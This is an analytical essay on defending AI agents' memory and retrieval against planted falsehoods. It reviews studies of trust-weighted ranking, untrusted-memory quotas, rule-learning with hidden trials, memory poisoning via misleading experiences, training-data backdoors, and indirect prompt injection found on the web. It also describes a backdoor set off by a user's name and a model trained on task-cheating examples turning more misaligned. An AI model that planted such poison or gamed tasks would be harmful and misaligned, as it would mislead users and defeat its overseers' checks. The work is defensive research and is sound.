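Nobody knows what f is in typical deployments. It depends partly on whether a service searches a curated collection or the open web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated collection, but that such a collection can't cover every question. An accounts agent that learns most new facts by email could have a high f.

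If a ranking weight buries the evidence for a question, that question will also fail every time somebody asks it, because the weight has no step for confirming a new fact with the user. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested a defence with such a step, which retrieves untrusted memories but stops them from triggering actions without the user's consent. In the simulation, each legitimate outside fact required one exchange with the user, after which the system stored it as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depended on how many distinct outside facts the agent used.

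### Why changing the weight doesn't help

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight on the additive trust term is usable in the conditions tested, because an attacker's lead in similarity is about as large as the ordinary spread of similarities in the store. This conclusion covers the whole range of weights, but the experiments tested only two.

Part of this follows from the formula alone. When two memories have the same untrusted label, the trust term adds the same amount to both, so a lie worded like the question ranks above a truth in ordinary words at every weight. Any weight strong enough to push the lie out of the context pushes the truth out first. Consistent with this, the raised weight left an average of 1.3 lies in the context on the original corpus but no true evidence in Corpus N.

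The weight could still achieve a less ambitious goal, which is to rank trusted evidence above the lies while keeping untrusted evidence somewhere in the 15 slots. The margin must exceed 0.32, the lies' average lead over the evidence, but stay below the lead that honest untrusted evidence has over the fifteenth-best trusted memory. For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.50 give a margin of 0.35. Karunanidhi doubts that any margin can meet both limits. That doubt seems justified for a store full of related conversations, but nobody has tested it. Even if such a margin worked, the lies would stay in the context because they match the question better than the honest evidence does.

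A designer could instead give new sources a better starting value, as *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* does by scoring unrated memories as neutral. In Aegis, labelling a new source unknown instead of untrusted would shrink the trust gap to 0.2. The source would then need a lead of 0.05 with the shipped weights, or 0.156 with the raised weight, to outrank trusted evidence. Honest new sources would reach the model more often, but a lie with a lead of 0.32 would outrank trusted evidence at either setting.

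### Multiplying by trust

Karunanidhi's experiments used one memory system, one embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors) and one model to answer the questions. The margin formula holds for any weighted sum, but whether it leads to total exclusion depends on how much similarity scores vary in a particular store. A model more easily misled by false information would have kept less than 35% of its accuracy under attack.

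Other systems multiply similarity by trust, for which the arithmetic is different. An untrusted memory now ranks higher if

sim(U) / sim(T) > λ(T) / λ(U),

where λ is the trust multiplier. Gao and colleagues tested this with a multiplier of 1.0 for an agent's original context, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for the output of tools and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The output of a tool then needs 2.5 times the similarity of a memory from the original context. If the best trusted memory is barely relevant, with a similarity of 0.2, a new fact from a tool needs only 0.5 to outrank it. Under Karunanidhi's raised weight it would need 0.744. Multiplication is therefore kinder to facts that fill a gap, whether they are true or false.

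Averaged over ten models, this reweighting cut the share of responses that followed the attacker's aim from 62.6% to 52.4%. Most of the reduction came from attacks that split a lie across several records, where the rate fell from 51.7% to 17.0%. These attacks need all their pieces in the context together, and the system retrieved only three memories. When a single record contained the whole lie, the rate barely changed, from 45.4% to 43.7%.

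Accuracy without an attack also hardly changed, at 94.0% compared with 94.4%. However, these tests placed the facts the agent needed in its original context, at full trust, so they couldn't measure whether the reweighting buries new ones. In a separate control, Gao and colleagues moved the needed facts into a later, legitimate update and had the system reject all updates. Accuracy was 2.2%, which shows how much can depend on new facts.

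Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, weighted documents by source, with multipliers from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their collection of 120 health documents included 10 misleading ones, written to match the test questions and labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72, but it lowered the share of misleading ones only from 0.32 to 0.28, and on two of the ten questions that share rose. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the reweighting pushed out honest documents with low trust, which left room for misleading ones. The numbers are rough because there were only ten questions, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about equal labels. Among documents with equally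 low trust, those that match the question least lose their places first, and they are more likely to be honest.

Burying a source can also stop it from ever earning trust. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises or lowers a source's reliability according to whether users judge the answers it contributed to as correct. A source the system never retrieves gets no feedback. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon saw this happen when they let their multipliers adapt over ten questions. The multiplier for government documents rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the multiplier for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog reached the top five.

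Trust can also matter more when an agent acts than when it ranks memories. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks memories by multiplying similarity by a trust score based on each memory's ancestry, and separately checks the supporting memories before the agent acts. In tests on 2,700 synthetic tasks, removing trust from the ranking raised unsafe actions of all kinds from 1.5% to 8.6%, but attacks with poisoned memories still never succeeded. When the check was removed instead, 34.9% of those attacks succeeded. A system with such a check can therefore rank new information more generously, at least where the danger is a harmful action rather than a false answer.

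### A quota for untrusted memories

Karunanidhi proposes to stop changing scores and instead set a minimum and a maximum for how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted: "a floor and a ceiling rather than a slope". Untrusted memories would always get some slots, even if many trusted memories competed with them, but never more than the maximum, however well they matched the question. Karunanidhi had not built this quota, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of it.

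The closest tested guarantee concerns access rights. The system in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) checks permissions before it ranks anything, so memories the reader isn't allowed to see can't take slots from those the reader can. This held in all 10,000 simulated histories. A quota on untrusted memories would protect trusted ones less fully, since untrusted memories could still displace up to a fixed number of them.

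Suppose retrieval fills 15 slots, with at most two untrusted memories, and ranks trusted and untrusted memories separately by similarity. The table compares this quota with the measured alternatives. The quota's entries and the whole last row are calculated from Karunanidhi's results, not measured.

| What the store holds | Trust ignored | Raised trust weight | Quota of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted evidence and three lies | Evidence and three lies | Evidence and 1.3 lies on average | Evidence and two lies |
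| Untrusted evidence and no lies | Evidence | No evidence | The two best-matching pieces of evidence |
| Untrusted evidence and three lies | Evidence and three lies | No evidence, possibly a lie or two | Two lies and no evidence |

When lies compete with trusted evidence, a quota of three or more would change nothing, because the lies filled only three slots without a quota. A quota of two would leave them with 13.3% of the context, compared with 8.8% under the raised weight, so it might well restore less accuracy.

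The quota's advantage is that it keeps some untrusted evidence. In Corpus N, when retrieval ignored trust, such evidence filled between seven and eight slots, about half of the context. Two slots are enough for an account number but may be too few for counting the trips a user took last year, if each trip came up in a different conversation.

When the truth and the lies are both untrusted, the quota can do worse than no defence. The lies match the question best, so they take both slots and crowd out honest evidence that would otherwise have appeared beside them. A quota of four would admit one piece of honest evidence, but only until the attacker wrote a fourth lie. A limit per sender would help against an attacker with one address, but not against one who uses many names. Retrieving more memories can also reduce accuracy. When Karunanidhi raised the number of slots from 15 to 50, with no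 lies in the store, accuracy on questions that draw on several conversations fell from 0.742 to 0.613, because the model counted things that only looked relevant.

The quota also relies on correct labels. If an attacker gets the agent to repeat a lie in its own summary, and that summary is labelled internal, the lie competes for the 13 trusted slots. Karunanidhi therefore recommends combining a quota with origin labels that survive rewriting, like those in Louck's design.

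Even a small quota would put both the old account and a notice of the new one in the accounts agent's context when an invoice arrives, so the agent could ask a clerk to call the supplier. With the raised weight and a well-filled store, the agent would probably see only the old account and send the payment there.

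## How can an agent learn from experience it cannot yet trust?

A supplier's account number affects only payments to that supplier. An agent that learns from experience also stores rules, and a single rule can affect many decisions. Suppose the accounts agent handles a few genuine changes of bank details and concludes that notices in a supplier's usual format need no phone call. That rule fits everything the agent has seen, but it puts payments to every supplier at risk of fraud. An overly cautious rule can also affect many payments. If one fraud leads the agent to conclude that all such notices are fake, it will keep paying accounts that suppliers have closed.

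Researchers who study learning describe this as a tension between stability, which means keeping what one has learned when new information is misleading, and plasticity, which means changing it when the new information is right. An agent facing a novel claim or a new lesson doesn't know which one it needs.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Psychologists have long studied this tension with pairs of words. Participants learn to answer word A with word B, and later to answer A with C. Some still say B after learning C, because the old memory interferes with the new one. Others say C when asked for the earlier answer, because the new memory has displaced the old.

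*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) adapts this experiment and three others to agent memory. In each of 56 episodes, a series of sessions establishes a fact and then presents either a valid update or an unreliable challenge, often among distracting details. The memory system then answers questions about the current value, the previous value, the source of the information and the order of events. Plasticity is the share of correct answers in episodes that call for an update, and stability is the share in episodes that call for keeping the old fact. Subtracting plasticity from 100% gives the update error, which is high when a system is too stable, and subtracting stability from 100% gives the preserve error, which is high when a system is too plastic.

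| Memory system | Overall accuracy | Update error | Preserve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 25.0% | 11.6% |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 45.5% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 71.4% | 45.5% |

Cognee leans towards stability and A-MEM slightly towards plasticity. Mem0 does worst on both measures, which shows that a poor memory can be both too rigid and too changeable. However, both errors count every kind of question, so a system that accepts an update but doesn't retain who reported it also gets a higher update error. The figures are therefore an imprecise measure of resistance to updates.

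Ding and Wu found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between LangMem and Graphiti, but answers to particular questions reveal differences. LangMem gave the current value correctly in 80.4% of cases and the previous value in 67.9%, while Graphiti managed 66.1% and 96.4%. An accounts agent that performs like LangMem may fail to recall the old account, which it would need if the change turned out to be fraudulent, while one that performs like Graphiti may miss a genuine change.

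In these tests, whether the agent should update depends largely on the source. For example, it should replace an old fact when the user corrects it, but not when it hears a rumour. Systems that rewrite memories heavily often lose the source information. Ding and Wu inspected wrong answers about sources and found that Mem0 had failed to keep the source in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 2 of 8 for A-MEM.

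### StepLearn: use a rule now, trust it later

An agent that waits for proof before using a lesson may repeat a mistake it could have avoided, but an agent that stores every lesson permanently will also store accidents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, address this with a system called StepLearn, which separates using a rule in the current episode from trusting it in later ones. An episode is one attempt at a task. StepLearn leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

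1. After each action, a program compares what the agent saw before and after. If the page changed, an error appeared, a reward arrived or the agent has made no progress for two steps, a small language model may propose a rule.
2. The rule consists of a condition, a recommended action and a prediction that a program can check. One recorded rule recommends clicking the account link on a shop's home page to reach the customer's account. It predicts that the web address will change and the task will move forward, and it treats an error message as evidence against the rule.
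3. StepLearn makes two copies. The agent can use the first from its next step, and StepLearn deletes this copy when the episode ends. It hides the second copy from the agent.
4. In later episodes, when the agent chooses the same type of action in a matching setting, StepLearn records the hidden rule's prediction before the action runs. It then checks whether the result supports the prediction, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
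5. Once the rule has enough support, StepLearn promotes it to a permanent memory that the agent can use in any later episode.

Episodes that helped produce a rule can't count as evidence for it, and every other episode counts at most once. If n episodes gave a clear result and n⁺ of them supported the rule, StepLearn promotes it when

n⁺ ≥ 2 and n⁺/n ≥ 0.67.

Two successes in the first two trials are therefore enough for promotion. Two out of three is 0.667, just below the threshold, so a rule that fails one of its first two trials needs three successes out of four. StepLearn can reject a rule that has failed at least twice and more often than it has succeeded. It can also withdraw a promoted rule.

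Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 155 tasks on simulated websites (WebArena-Lite) and 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), with five attempts at each task. The strongest competitor was EvoTest, which revises the agent's set-up after complete episodes. The table shows average success rates, including those of three reduced versions of StepLearn.

| Tasks and model | EvoTest | StepLearn | Learns only after each episode | Can't use new rules in the same episode | Doesn't demote unhelpful rules |
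|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 59.9% | 56.6% | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| Household, GPT-5-mini | 71.3% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| Websites, Qwen3.5 | 55.6% | 57.8% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Household, Qwen3.5 | 83.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 84.2% |

Using new rules immediately helps most on websites with Qwen3.5, where withholding them until later episodes lowers performance by 6.6 percentage points. On household tasks, StepLearn's ability to demote rules that turn out badly matters more. Without it, success with GPT-5-mini fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, evidently because some harmful rules had passed their trials.

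None of the reduced versions removes the promotion test, so the experiments show that the whole system works well, but not how much the hidden trials contribute compared with promoting every rule immediately. On websites, the agent also retrieves examples from earlier successful episodes, and these examples don't have to pass the test.

### How long a useful rule has to wait

Suppose a rule's conditions recur in a share p of episodes, independently each time. The average wait for one trial is 1/p episodes, and for two it is 2/p. With p = 0.05, that makes 40 episodes. The chance that the rule is still waiting after 40 episodes is

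0.95⁴⁰ + 40 · 0.05 · 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.40,

and it takes 93 episodes for this chance to fall to 5%. These figures assume that every trial gives a clear result in the rule's favour. If half the trials are undecided, the average wait doubles to 80 episodes.

An agent that processes invoices may complete forty episodes in a few days, but it would need two years to test a rule about year-end accounts twice. The benchmarks allow rare rules to be tested sooner because every task recurs in each of the five rounds. Even a rule that fits only one task can get its second trial two rounds after the agent learned it.

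Two trials are also weak evidence. If a useless rule's prediction comes true half the time by luck, the rule passes its first two trials in 25% of cases. If StepLearn required five supporting episodes, such a rule would pass its first five trials only 3% of the time, but the average wait would rise to 100 episodes. Meanwhile, the agent could rediscover the rule in each episode where it would help, but only after reaching the point where the lesson becomes apparent.

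### What a successful prediction leaves open

Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn's reliability but did not test it against an attacker. An attacker could benefit from the copy that works immediately, because that copy is untested and the attacker may want only one payment. Hiding the second copy limits how far a bad rule spreads but does not limit the harm it does in the first episode.

The trials may not stop the rule later either. Suppose the accounts agent learns to update a supplier's record whenever an email in the usual format announces a new account. The rule predicts that the next payment will go through without an error. A payment to a fraudster's account also goes through, so the prediction would come true in every fraud, and the supplier would complain only after the trial had ended. A better prediction would be that the supplier confirms receipt, but then each trial would take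 weeks.

StepLearn also matches a rule to the agent's behaviour by setting and type of action, such as a click, so a click on a different link might count in the rule's favour. Stricter matching could leave new rules untested, because the agent can't see a hidden rule and might never try an unusual action that the rule recommends. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether following a rule causes better results.

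### Adding provenance to the value of a lesson

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, did include an attacker. They studied agents on small devices, including robots, that store lessons from experience and exchange them with other agents. Their system, CURATOR, gives each lesson m the score

ρ(m) = [V(m) − λH(m)] / b(m),

where V is its expected usefulness, H its expected harm, b the memory it takes up and λ the weight on harm. CURATOR uses this score to decide which lessons to keep, which to share and which to accept from others. Harm is the sum of two risks: that a lesson from one task misleads the agent on another, and that it comes from a doubtful source.

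An attacker can write a lesson that looks useful, so V offers no protection. About 80% of attacks succeeded without the provenance term, but none did with it, whether the attacker planted two lessons or fifteen. The term barely changed ordinary task accuracy, which was 0.605 with it and 0.604 without.

The gate scores each lesson on its origin (outside, a peer or the agent itself), how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected instruction. Wu and colleagues explain that a genuine lesson from a peer also has an outside origin, but passes because it scores low on the other two measures. If so, a planted lesson worded as an ordinary observation should look much like a genuine one when it first arrives. The zero success rate combines attacks in three published styles, so it doesn't show how the gate treats false lessons that contain no instruction.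 An attacker who forged the origin label to make a lesson look like the agent's own succeeded in 30% of cases with fifteen planted lessons.

### Correct experiences that teach the wrong rule

Checking experiences individually can also fail because the mistake arises when the agent generalises from them. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual cases in which an uncommon method was right, and warned of severe consequences for not using it. When the agents reflected on these cases, they adopted the method as a general rule. One agent learned from weather disasters to check the forecast before booking any travel, and then did so for an indoor business meeting.

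With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 59% of mathematics questions, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tool-use tasks. Using a language model to check inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and bad logic reduced the success rates of four earlier attacks to below 15% in mathematics, but reduced this attack's rate only to 40%. The rule also comes from the agent's own reflection, and Wang and colleagues argue that agents examine their own reflections less strictly than outside input. This is another form of laundering. Origin labels that are kept when content is summarized would address it, but they would also mark good lessons from outside experience as untrusted.

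The individual cases were more misleading than the phrase "locally correct" suggests. Correct solutions without the warnings misled the agent on only 15% of mathematics questions. Most of the attack's effect came from the warnings, which are difficult to check because they describe things that might have happened. The attack was also much weaker when ordinary cases made up most of the batch the agent reflected on. An agent facing a new kind of task has few ordinary cases for comparison, so it is probably easiest to mislead when it is just starting to learn.

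Wang and colleagues had the agent look for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, which reduced the attack's success rate to 37% in mathematics, 27% in medicine and 46% in tool use. A debate among several agents reduced it further, to 29%, 21% and 31%. Both defences gather evidence about where the rule fails, which is more useful here than rechecking whether the original case was correct.

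*MemForm* separates several ways in which authentic experiences can mislead. In one test, their context makes a rule seem to apply more widely than it does. The misleading memory changed the decisions of six models in 47% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, counting only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory. With the misleading memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still behaved correctly in 99.4% of situations where the rule applied, but in only 26.7% of those where it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52%.

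This is a problem for trials like StepLearn's. If later episodes resemble those that produced the rule, the trials will almost always support it. They can expose the error only if some come from situations outside the rule's proper range, and a system that matches rules to familiar settings may not run such trials.

Another test in *MemForm* changes only which authentic experiences the agent keeps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly in 28.8% of cases when it learned from a misleading selection and in 96.2% when it learned from the full set, though the full set also contained more evidence. The result suggests a risk for trust-earning filters, because they also select experiences. A filter that holds back surprising cases until they gain support could leave the agent with a one-sided set. An accidentally one-sided set may do less harm than the selections in *MemForm*, which were designed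 to mislead.

The order of experiences matters too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly in 77.5% of cases when it received experiences in random order, but in 42.1% when the same experiences came in an order chosen to mislead it. Wei and colleagues' A-MemGuard, which compares the conclusions that an agent draws from its memories, reduced the success of such ordering attacks from 56.8% to 21.4%. It did not reduce the success of attacks that used a misleading selection of experiences, which was 68.9% without the defence and 69.9% with it.

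### An agent that learns from its own mistakes

Bad lessons can accumulate without an attacker. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, gave an agent a store of ten records about one invented fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight random records, answered a question and added its answer to the store. In 8 of the first 15 runs, the share of false records fell below 31%, but in the other 7 it ended above 51%, usually close to 100%.

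A gate that admitted only answers consistent with the majority made matters worse, leaving stores about 99% false for every model. Verified answers helped more when they came early than when the same number came late. A company with a limited budget for checking an agent's lessons should therefore probably spend much of it when the agent starts work on a new subject. However, the experiment used a store that never deletes anything and retrieves records at random, and the results changed considerably when Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity.

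### When new data changes the weights

If an agent learns through further training instead of an external store, its operator has no separate rule to hide while trials run. The operator could try to reproduce StepLearn's safeguard by training a test copy of the model on the new data alone and adding the data to the main training set only if the copy behaves well.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch of training data that appears harmless when tested alone can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, when it is mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean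 lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned somebody else.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the number task with the name. Training could link German to either, and it favours the task because the task is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so nothing unusual appears. The clean examples show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the hidden behaviour is

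L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)].

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values and use 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the model is only a possible explanation and doesn't account for cases in which a large amount of poison works without clean data.

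The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asked it to cheat. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when ordinary examples made up 80% of the training data. The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often this would happen in a large training run.

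A test copy should therefore train on the new data mixed with the data that will accompany it. Even then, the tester may not know which cue to try. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. Their suggestion complicates the use of provenance, because a source label that protects an external memory could become a cue if it stays in the training text. An operator could keep such labels in a separate record.

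Poisoned data can be harmful even when it makes up a small share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage. Clarke and colleagues, citing that work, put the number needed at about 250 documents for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

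### Undoing what a model has learned

Further training on clean data may remove a backdoor in some settings, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to survive a user's later training on new tasks. Methods that help a model remember old tasks also made this backdoor last longer, preserving the planted behaviour along with useful skills.

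Research on knowledge editing offers a more precise remedy. Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model by altering selected weights, and an attacker can use it to insert a false one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that two common editing methods suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. By switching off a small set of the edited weights, the researchers reversed more than 70% of the edits they had not used to find that set. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also reverses edits using only the weights, without a record of what the attacker changed.

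Reversing every edit would also discard true updates, so *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. Somebody still has to know which edited facts are false. Detectors can help find edits, but some of those edits may be corrections to outdated facts. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that detectors trained on particular editing methods don't generalise well to others, and that edits to weights are hard to reverse without the original model.

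The surest remedy is therefore to save a copy of the weights before each round of training and restore it if the data proves false. This removes the lie but also everything true that the model has learned since, so the operator must repeat the later training without the poisoned data. If a company trains its accounts agent every week and discovers a fraud after two months, it has about eight rounds to repeat.

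## How common must planted falsehoods be before distrust pays?

A company that checks every new claim or delays every new lesson loses time even if nobody attacks it. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the base rate, which is the share of new claims that are planted falsehoods, regardless of the evidence about any particular claim.

### Accepting or refusing

Let p be the base rate and x what a filter observes about a claim. As before, P(x) is the probability of observing x if the claim is true, and Q(x) the probability if it is a lie. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the claim is a lie:

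Pr(lie | x) / Pr(true | x) = [p / (1 − p)] · [Q(x) / P(x)].

The first factor is the odds that a message is a lie before the filter reads it. The second is how many times more likely a lie is to look like that message than a truth is. If a fraudster copies a genuine notice so well that the second factor is 1, reading the notice leaves the probability of a lie at p.

The filter has to decide anyway. Suppose that accepting a lie costs L, refusing a truth costs G, and correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of pL and refusing one of (1 − p)G, so accepting is cheaper when

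pL < (1 − p)G, or L/G < (1 − p)/p.

In Corpus M, the first of Karunanidhi's two mixed corpora, about 6% of the untrusted material was false, so the ratio of true to false items, (1 − p)/p, was about 16. At that ratio, refusing all untrusted material would do less harm than accepting it all only if accepting a falsehood did more than about 16 times as much harm as losing a truth. The 6% comes from how Karunanidhi built the corpus and doesn't describe any real store. The ratio would be 99 if 1% of the material were false, and 999 if 0.1% were.

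A single trust threshold can't suit every claim in a store, because the stakes differ greatly between claims. A wrong playlist count does about as much harm as a missing one, so an assistant should accept such claims as long as fewer than half are lies. If a fraudulent notice would cost the company a $50,000 payment and refusing a genuine one would cost $500 in late fees, L/G is 100, and refusing is better once more than about 1% of such notices are fraudulent.

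### Paying to ask

The accounts agent can also have a clerk call the supplier. If a call always reveals the truth, the expected cost of this option is just the cost of the call, c. With p = 0.06, L = 100 and G = 5, the expected cost is 6 for accepting and 4.7 for refusing, so calling is the best choice when c is below 4.7.

The idea goes back to Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state the rule as follows: work out the expected loss of the best available answer, and decline to answer if it exceeds the cost of declining. Chow treated all errors as equally bad, but later work extended the rule to unequal losses like the ones here. Applied to the agent, it recommends asking when

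c < min[pL, (1 − p)G],

which is the same as c/L < p < 1 − c/G. At a price of 2, asking is best for every base rate between 2% and 60%. A company that can make cheap calls therefore doesn't need to know p at all precisely.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. The voucher from earlier confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the agent refuses whatever the voucher doesn't confirm, these errors add 0.06 · 0.05 · 100 = 0.3 for lies that get through and 0.94 · 0.2 · 5 = 0.94 for true claims that the agent refuses. Asking now costs c + 1.24, so it is worthwhile only if c is below about 3.5. By the odds formula, a confirmation lowers the probability of a lie from 6% to 0.4%, and a missing confirmation raises it to 23%.

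A company may find it hard to estimate what a clerk's time is worth. Franc and colleagues also analyse a version in which the system must answer a fixed share of cases and minimise the losses from its errors on those. They prove that the optimal strategy has the same form, a threshold on expected loss. With enough staff for 20 calls a day, the company would call about the notices with the most at stake. If all the notices looked alike and involved the same sum, it could only choose among them at random.

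### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

A filter that partly separates truths from lies can save calls by flagging only suspicious claims. But if lies are rare, most of the flagged claims will be true. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works this out for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small site that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% are. The detection rate affects this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of the intruders' entries reduces it from two thirds to 58%.

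The table does the same for an agent that receives 10,000 new claims, of which 0.1% are lies. The filter flags 90% of the lies and 5% of the true claims, far better than any filter could do with well-copied notices.

| | Planted lies | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 1.8% of the flagged claims are lies. MemShield, which detects coordinated writes, would do worse. At its average detection rate of 99% and false-alarm rate of 9.6%, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

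A filter can be useful even when 98% of its alarms are false, as they are here. If accepting a lie costs L = 100 and losing a truth costs G = 5, accepting all 10,000 claims costs the company 1,000. Refusing the flagged claims costs 2,600, because losing 500 truths costs more than accepting the nine lies the filter catches. Asking about the flagged claims at a price of 1 each brings the total down to 609, including 100 for the lie that the filter missed. Refusing the flagged claims would beat accepting everything if a lie cost more than about 56 times as much as a lost truth.

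These sums assume that the clerk checks the last claim as carefully as the first. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also mentions the old security lore that intruders should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A clerk who finds nine frauds in 509 calls may start approving claims without calling, and the company then pays for checks that no longer give it any information.

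When attacks are rare, even a search with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly harmless pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands aimed at AI systems, then reviewed the matches. The phrases appeared on 20,350 pages, but only 9,676 of these contained a real injection. Many of the others were tutorials or news articles about such attacks. The search wrongly flagged only about nine pages per million, yet more than half of the flagged pages were harmless. Google ran a similar search and also found that simple pattern matching returned mostly harmless text.

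### The rate among the claims an agent retrieves

The base rate across a whole store can be badly misleading, because an agent acts only on the claims it retrieves. If the system retrieves lies with probability r₁ and comparable truths with probability r₂, the odds of a lie among the retrieved claims are

[p / (1 − p)] · (r₁ / r₂).

When the system ignored trust in Corpus M, harmless untrusted memories filled about one of the 15 context slots. The lies had filled three slots in the original corpus. If they did so again, three quarters of the untrusted memories that reached the model were false, compared with 6% of those in the store. Retrieval would have picked all the lies but only about one in 48 of the harmless untrusted memories, raising the odds that an untrusted memory was false nearly fiftyfold. At p = 0.75, the expected loss in the running example is 75 for accepting a memory and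 1.25 for refusing it.

Corpus M exaggerates the effect because none of its harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so few of them matched the question. In Corpus N, the evidence was untrusted and filled seven or eight slots. Three lies alongside that many honest memories would be roughly 30% of the total, still far above the 4.8% at which refusing becomes better than accepting in the example.

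In other experiments, a small amount of planted text also reached a large share of tasks. Yang and colleagues inserted a single malicious instruction into what an agent read and let it keep working in the same field. The agent retrieved some form of the instruction in 31% to 93% of later tasks, depending on the memory system and whether the attacker had tuned the text. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several fields, the range was 5% to 44%. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, used planted snippets of about 13 words to test systems that search the web and write reports. With poisoning ratios between 0.1% and 3.1%, the snippets reached the systems in 57% to 90% of cases.

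If lies cluster on topics where somebody stands to gain, their rate, p, must be below the store's average on other topics, such as playlist counts, where hardly anybody profits from a lie. A company should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of claim. It should decide whether to trust a claim when the agent is about to use it, because the topic and the stakes are not both known until then.

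### What is known about real attacks

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measured base rate for plain false facts in the memories of working agents. IC3's $3 billion figure for business email compromise is a total of losses, which can't be turned into a rate without the number of genuine account changes.

The closest available estimate of p, the share of web pages containing planted falsehoods, is the count by Khodayari and colleagues, who found injections in about eight pages per million. If p were that low, refusing web content would make sense only when believing a lie did about 124,000 times as much harm as missing a truth. But the figure is a lower bound, since the search covered known phrases and missed most material behind logins. The injections are also commands rather than false claims, and many aren't attacks on the reader. Some website owners use them to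 identify bots or keep AI systems away from their content, and the most common template asks for random numbers.

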